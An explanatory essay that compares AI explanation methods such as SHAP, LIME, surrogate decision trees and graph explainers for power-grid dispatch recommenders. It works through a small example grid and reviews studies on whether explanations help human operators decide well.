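LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, makes many small variations of the current inputs, runs the model on each, and fits a simple model to the results, usually a linear one. Variations close to the actual situation count for more in the fit. The slopes of the simple model are the explanation. A simple model that imitates a complicated one is called a surrogate. LIME's surrogate is valid only near the current situation, while other surrogates imitate the model everywhere. For instance, a developer might record thousands of a recommender's choices and train a decision tree to reproduce them, so that a person can read the tree's yes-or-no questions.

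Some power-system models are graph neural networks, which treat the grid as nodes joined by lines and repeatedly update each node with information from its neighbours. *Graph Machine Learning* (2026), a review of their use in power systems, notes that this updating makes it hard to trace which part of the grid produced a given output. Saliency methods measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in each input. GNNExplainer searches for a small part of the graph that carries as much information as possible about the model's prediction, and displays it.

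### SHAP on the worked grid

In the worked grid with the tie closed, losing one A–B circuit puts 192 MW on the other. Suppose we use SHAP to explain the formula for the flow on the surviving circuit, $0.6P_B + 0.2P_C$, with the usual loads of 140 MW at B and 400 MW at C as the reference.

| Loads that have their actual values | Flow on the surviving circuit |
|---|---|
| Neither | 164 MW |
| B only (160 MW) | 176 MW |
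| C only (480 MW) | 180 MW |
| Both | 192 MW |

With two inputs there are two orders. Switching B's load to its actual value adds 12 MW whether it comes first or second, and switching C's adds 16 MW. SHAP therefore gives

$$192 = 164 + 12 \text{ (load at B)} + 16 \text{ (load at C)}$$

A power-flow study would confirm every number. Redispatch at C takes three times as many megawatts as at B for the same relief, but a display would probably show two bars, with C's the longer, and a dispatcher could reasonably conclude that they should act at C. C's bar would be longer only because C's load has risen by four times as much as B's.

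Other attribution methods rank the two loads differently:

| Method | Load at B | Load at C | Meaning of the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME or saliency | 0.6 | 0.2 | Extra flow for each extra megawatt of load |
| SHAP, reference 140 and 400 MW | 12 MW | 16 MW | Shares of the rise above the usual flow |
| Slope multiplied by load | 96 MW | 96 MW | Shares of the whole flow, measured from zero load |

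All three rows are correct, although B matters more in the first, C matters more in the second, and they matter equally in the third. A dispatcher shown two bars labelled "importance" could not tell which question they answered.

The split also leaves out most of what the dispatcher needs. It doesn't identify the contingency, because somebody had to choose which circuit was lost and which to watch before SHAP could divide the 192. If the model had reported only a highest post-contingency loading of 107%, SHAP would have divided that between B and C in the same way, and the dispatcher still wouldn't know that losing an A–B circuit caused it.

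It also doesn't show what opening the tie would do. The tie isn't an input to the formula, and if a developer made it one but left it closed in the reference, its share would be zero because it hadn't changed. If the tie were open in the reference, the starting flow would be 140 MW, and SHAP would divide the 52 MW increase to 192 MW into 16 for B's load, 8 for C's and 28 for the tie. But opening the tie tonight would take 32 MW off the circuit. SHAP gives 28 because it averages the tie's effect over four combinations of usual and actual loads. The effect is 32 MW with tonight's actual loads, and 24, 16 and 40 MW in the other three combinations.

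An attribution doesn't show redispatch at B, because it divides up a result that the model has already produced. Chowdhury and Li's list of uses reflects this, since dividing up the output can identify the variables that push a grid towards instability.

### Inputs that move together

The loads at B and C probably rise and fall together, since the same cold evening affects both. SHAP then needs a rule for what to assume about an input that still has its reference value. Beechey and colleagues describe two common rules. The marginal approach draws the unknown input from its usual range, regardless of the other inputs. The conditional approach draws it from the values that normally accompany the known inputs.

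The choice between the marginal and conditional approaches can change which loads an explanation credits. Suppose the tie is open, so that after the outage the surviving A–B circuit carries only B's load, and that B's load always rises by 1 MW for every 4 MW at C. If B's load rises from 140 to 160 MW and C's from 400 to 480 MW, the flow on the circuit rises by 20 MW. The marginal approach attributes all 20 MW to B. The conditional approach attributes 10 MW to each load, because B's load can be calculated from C's. A dispatcher would then read that C's load put 10 MW on a circuit it can't reach.

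That answer correctly describes the information the inputs carry, but not how the grid works. The marginal approach avoids this mistake but, as Beechey and colleagues point out, it includes combinations of inputs that never occur. These combinations do no harm when the model is a formula, but a neural network may give arbitrary results for a winter-evening load at B beside a summer-night load at C, or for a set of loads that doesn't match the generation, because its training data contained no such cases.

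The problem also appeared in tests by Sadric, Pütz and colleagues (2026). In *Assessing Explanations of Graph Neural Networks for Dynamic Stability Assessment*, they first tried their explanation methods on a 39-bus grid where the equations give the right answer. The network had to predict the active power at each bus, the power that does useful work. Active power depends on voltages and voltage angles at the bus and its neighbours, not on reactive power. At one bus they examined, the method correctly ranked voltage angle as the most important input and gave no importance to a dummy input of shuffled values. Across all buses, however, reactive power ranked highest because in the data it tends to be high where active power is high. The explanation was faithful to the network, which was using this correlation.

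### The agent's score and the dispatcher's question

Recommenders like enliteAI's use reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and reward in a simulator. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how researchers apply SHAP to such an agent. The agent takes in the state and outputs an action, and SHAP divides the action's score among the variables that describe the state.

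Suppose an agent has learned to score opening the tie at 0.9 whenever C's load exceeds 420 MW, and at 0.1 otherwise. With the same reference loads as before, SHAP would attribute 0.8 to C's load and nothing to B's. If LIME varied the loads by up to 50 MW around tonight's values, it would attribute nothing to either, because the score is 0.9 throughout that range. Both explanations describe the agent accurately, but its 420 MW limit is correct only when B's load is 160 MW. With 170 MW at B and 410 MW at C, losing an A–B circuit would overload the other at 184 MW. Opening the tie would relieve the overload, but the agent would score that action at 0.1. With 120 MW at B and 430 MW at C, there would be no overload to relieve, but the agent would score the action at 0.9.

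A dispatcher who took the attribution as a statement about the grid would conclude that B's load doesn't matter. Beechey and colleagues illustrate the difference with a self-driving car at a junction. A road sign points right and the car turns right, so the sign explains the car's behaviour. But both roads are the same length, so the sign doesn't affect how far the car travels. They distinguish behaviour, outcomes, and predictions of outcomes, and show that earlier uses of Shapley values on learning agents didn't explain outcomes, which most of a dispatcher's five questions are about.

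The most direct attempt to explain a grid agent replaces it with a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates it. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) trained an agent to choose among 219 actions on a simulated grid with 14 substations and 20 lines. They collected states in which at least one line was above 85% of its limit, recorded three of the agent's choices for each, and trained a decision tree with at most 100 leaves to imitate those choices.

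The tree chose the agent's favourite action in 78.3% of test states, and its choice was among the agent's top three in 99.9%. So in about one state in five, a dispatcher would be reading the tree's reasons for a different action. One branch near the top of the tree holds 89.6% of the samples and leads to the same reconfiguration of one substation. This makes the match less impressive, because an imitator could score well by proposing that action nearly every time.

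Dmitruka and Freivalds then shuffled the inputs to measure which ones each model depended on. The agent relied mainly on line loading, while the tree relied mainly on which busbar each element was connected to. The tree therefore reproduces most of the agent's choices using mainly different inputs. Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest that the tree's reliance on busbars may suit operators, who think about switching in those terms, but no operators took part in the study.

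The tree makes more sense as a recommender in its own right. It kept the grid running to the end in 59 of 100 simulated episodes of up to three weeks, compared with 37 for the agent and 3 for doing nothing. The sequence of questions it followed would then be a true account of how it chose, but a thin one, because an explanation such as "This element is on that busbar, so reconfigure the substation" includes no overload, contingency or flow. In one episode, the tree also briefly drove a line above 120% of its limit.

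Methods developed outside the grid come closer to answering a dispatcher's questions. *TalkToAgent* (2025) uses a language model to answer questions such as why an agent took action a instead of action b. It simulates both actions and compares the future states and rewards. A user can also ask about a more cautious or more aggressive way of running the process. Another technique generates an input counterfactual, a similar state in which the agent would have acted differently. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) reports that such explanations have helped people understand agents in controlled studies, but only in simplified settings such as Atari games.

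### Attribution against topology changes

After their test on the 39-bus grid, Sadric and colleagues tackled a harder problem, predicting whether a grid will ride through a fault. They used 1,000 synthetic grids of 70 to 80 buses, supplied entirely by renewables. For each bus, they simulated 1,000 disturbances, and the network predicted the share of disturbances after which every component stayed within its limits. The simulations took about 50,000 hours of processor time. The network's predictions explained about 97% of the variation in that share.

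Several attribution methods ranked the type of node as the network's most important input. A node was either a load or an inverter, the device that connects wind and solar plants to the grid. Power, conductance and the other continuous quantities at a node had almost no influence. To check this, Sadric and colleagues retrained the network with fewer inputs. With the line data and only the type of each node, it still explained 90% of the variation. With the continuous quantities instead of the types, it explained about 2%.

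They consider the reliance on type physically sensible, because inverters and loads obey different equations, but acknowledge that the data can't show whether the network uses a pattern or the physical cause. Either way, the explanation would be of little use to a dispatcher, because switching can't turn an inverter into a load.

In the second part of the study, software searched for changes that would make the grid more stable. It found the bus with the lowest predicted stability, removed each line in turn, and reran the prediction. It accepted a removal only if the grid stayed connected, the lowest predicted stability at any bus did not fall, and no bus's predicted stability fell by more than 0.05. Across 150 test grids, the best removal raised the predicted stability of the weakest bus by 45% on average.

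A dispatcher could act on the result of this search. Running it with a power-flow solver on the worked grid would mean removing each of the five circuits in turn, and only removing the tie would leave the grid N-1 secure. Sadric and colleagues call attribution passive because it shows what influences a prediction but not how to improve the situation. However, the 45% is the network's own estimate of its suggestions, and choosing the removal with the best predicted result tends to favor cases where the model overestimates the benefit. Nobody has yet simulated whether the grids would be more stable, and Sadric and colleagues offer the search as a filter before proper simulation.

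*Graph Machine Learning* describes the search for the smallest graph change that alters a prediction as particularly underexplored. Graph explainers have so far mostly highlighted parts of the grid in its current state, and the highlights can be unstable. In the Karlsruhe-Potsdam study, GNNExplainer agreed with the other methods at only one combination of settings, so the researchers left it out of their main analysis.

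### Highlighting errors in a grid model

Hartmann's master's thesis from Freiburg, *Improving the Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2025), examines how useful highlights are to someone who has to act on them. It uses a graph network that the Fraunhofer Institute for Solar Energy Systems built for distribution grids, the lower-voltage networks that supply homes. Companies' digital models of these grids often contain mistakes, such as a line drawn to the wrong house connection. The graph network flags nodes that look wrongly connected, and the company then has to decide whether to correct its digital model or send someone to look.

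In Hartmann's opening example, the network flags a node and the explainer highlights the line that is in error as the main reason, as a user would hope. Hartmann then inspected 30 cases by hand, concentrating on the network's mistakes. When the network flagged a sound node, the real error was often right next to it. The explanation pointed to that error about as often as it pointed somewhere else, as far as 30 cases can show. Hartmann concludes that a company couldn't derive from the explanations a fixed rule for what to do.

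The method failed entirely on missing connections, because an explainer that highlights lines can't highlight one that isn't in the model. The same limit applies to contingencies. The reason for opening the tie is what would happen if the grid lost an A–B circuit. Highlighting parts of tonight's intact grid could at most colour both A–B circuits, without showing that the trouble starts when one of them is lost.

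Hartmann also scored eight explainers by how well they reflected the network's workings. One score, fidelity+, is the share of predictions that change when the software removes the highlighted part. It was between about 0.01 and 0.25 for nodes the network classified correctly, and between 0.7 and 0.85 for those it got wrong. Most correct answers were "no error" on ordinary nodes, where there may be little to highlight. By this measure, the explanations reflected the network best when it was wrong. A high fidelity score is therefore no sign that the advice is right, though a dispatcher who saw one could easily assume it is. The explanations haven't been shown to grid companies' staff, which Hartmann leaves to future work.

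### The methods against the five needs

The table compares each kind of method against the five questions. Its last column covers methods that simulate both the recommended action and an alternative, then compare the results, as *TalkToAgent* does.

| Need | SHAP and LIME | Surrogate tree | Graph explainer | Input counterfactual | Comparison of simulated actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which contingency? | No: the outage is fixed before the calculation starts | Only if the tree's inputs include post-contingency results | Partly: can highlight the area, but not a loss that hasn't happened | No: gives the loads at which the overload ends | Only if the simulation includes outages |
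| Does it fit physics and practice? | Partly: shows the size and direction of each load's effect on the model | Partly: a dispatcher can compare its rules with practice | Partly: shows whether the model used a sensible part of the grid | Partly: gives a limit that a power-flow study can confirm | Partly: shows the effect and leaves the cause to the reader |
| What else could be done? | No: ranks inputs, which are mostly not actions | No: each path ends in one action | No: highlights the grid as it stands | No: changes loads the dispatcher can't change | Yes, for the actions someone asks about |
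| How sure? | No: the shares add up whether the output is right or wrong | Partly: mixed choices at an end point show where the recommender wavered | No: a line's importance isn't a probability | Partly: shows the distance to the limit, not the chance of crossing it | Only if repeated for several forecasts |
| What will the flows be? | No: divides a flow that the model has already calculated | No: outputs an action | No: marks lines without giving megawatts | No: describes other loads under the same layout | Yes, if a power-flow solver runs the simulation |

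The method in the last column does best because it relies on the simulator. Dispatchers already do this when they run a power-flow study with and without a remedy, and it needs no access to the machine-learning model.

Developers could improve the entries in the other columns by choosing a better quantity to explain. SHAP applied to the difference between the flow with the tie closed and the flow with it open would divide the 32 MW of relief between the loads. The relief is $0.2P_C - 0.4P_B$, which is 24 MW at the reference loads. C's extra load adds 16 MW and B's subtracts 8 MW. This nearly explains the mechanism, because it shows that opening the tie helps more as C's load grows and less as B's does. But the developer has to know beforehand that the tie, this contingency and this circuit are the ones that matter.

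### Where these methods earn their place

General-purpose explanation methods suit people who need to know about the model, such as an engineer who has to approve a recommender and wants to find its faults. For the invented agent, an attribution share of zero for B's load would give the engineer a reason to test evenings with unusual loads at B, and those tests would expose the rule's two kinds of mistake.

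Sadric and colleagues call explanation a diagnostic tool that may lead developers to refine a model or reject it. In the Karlsruhe-Potsdam study, for example, attribution showed that the network relied almost entirely on node type, which its high score had not revealed. A TSO could then ask whether such a network was fit to compare two operating plans for the same grid, in which every node keeps its type. Dmitruka and Freivalds's tree likewise lets a reader see at a glance how much the policy depends on one substation. They warn that rules about busbars may fail when the same layout occurs with different flows.

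Attribution might also reveal a bad input. Chowdhury and Li report that researchers use explanation methods to make the detection of falsified grid data more transparent and to locate the attack. If a recommender had relied heavily on the false output that a facility declared in the TenneT event, a long bar beside that input might have led someone to check the figure. If the recommender had given the facility little weight, the bar would have been short and the error would have gone unnoticed.

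In a control room, the engineer and the dispatcher are different people. In *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) write that engineers deliver a ranked list of influential variables and think they have given a transparent reason, while decision-makers want to know how the prediction would change under a feasible intervention and whether they can trust the data. They draw on their own projects and the literature and report no interviews with decision-makers, but their description matches the difference between what SHAP's bars show and what a dispatcher asks.

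### Do explanations improve decisions?

An explanation that dispatchers find clear might still not improve their decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested whether explanations helped people judge whether reviews were positive or negative and answer questions from a law-school admission test. An AI about as accurate as the participants advised them, with or without explanations. People did better with the AI's help, but explanations added nothing to that gain. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong.

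That result matters more in a control room than the finding of no benefit. Suppose a recommender makes 100 proposals, 90 of them good, and explanations raise acceptance of both good and bad proposals from 60% to 80%. Dispatchers would accept 18 more good proposals and 2 more bad ones. The explanations would do harm overall if the harm from a bad switching action were more than nine times the benefit of a good one, which is plausible when the bad one cuts off power to a town.

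Later experiments are more encouraging about explanations that make an AI's advice easier to check. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, ran five studies in which 731 participants solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the effort of agreeing. Explanations reduced the acceptance of wrong advice when the maze was hard and the explanation made checking much easier. Reliance on the AI also varied with the money at stake. Fok and Weld (2024), in *In Search of Verifiability*, similarly conclude from a review of earlier experiments that an explanation helps people decide only so far as it lets them verify the answer, and that most explanations don't make this possible.

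By that standard, SHAP's bars are a poor aid for dispatchers. A dispatcher has no independent figure to compare with a share of 16 MW for the load at C, and even with one would only be checking the software's arithmetic. Dispatchers can easily verify the flows before and after opening the tie, because power-flow studies are already part of their job. This gives some reason to expect that explanations matched to what dispatchers want would do better than the ones in Bansal and colleagues' experiment.

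An accurate display can make a bad recommendation more convincing without showing what is wrong with it. If C's load is 510 MW, opening the tie is bad advice because it leaves the A–C pair insecure. A display could still truthfully name the loss of an A–B circuit and show that opening the tie reduces the flow on the surviving circuit from 198 to 160 MW. A dispatcher would want both facts, and a study of that outage would confirm them. Showing the worst loading after any contingency beside that reduction would expose the mistake in one line.

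This suggests choosing what to show by whether it could count against the proposal, and checking dispatchers' wishes against that.

Unlike dispatchers, the people in Bansal and colleagues' study and in the maze experiments weren't professionals responsible for a power grid, and they couldn't run their own simulations. The engineer who tried ACAT ignored much of its advice. A dispatcher who starts out that sceptical may lose more by rejecting good proposals than by accepting bad ones, so an explanation that made him more likely to accept good and bad proposals alike might help him. This would help only while the recommender was right often enough, and he might become less sceptical after a few months of good advice.
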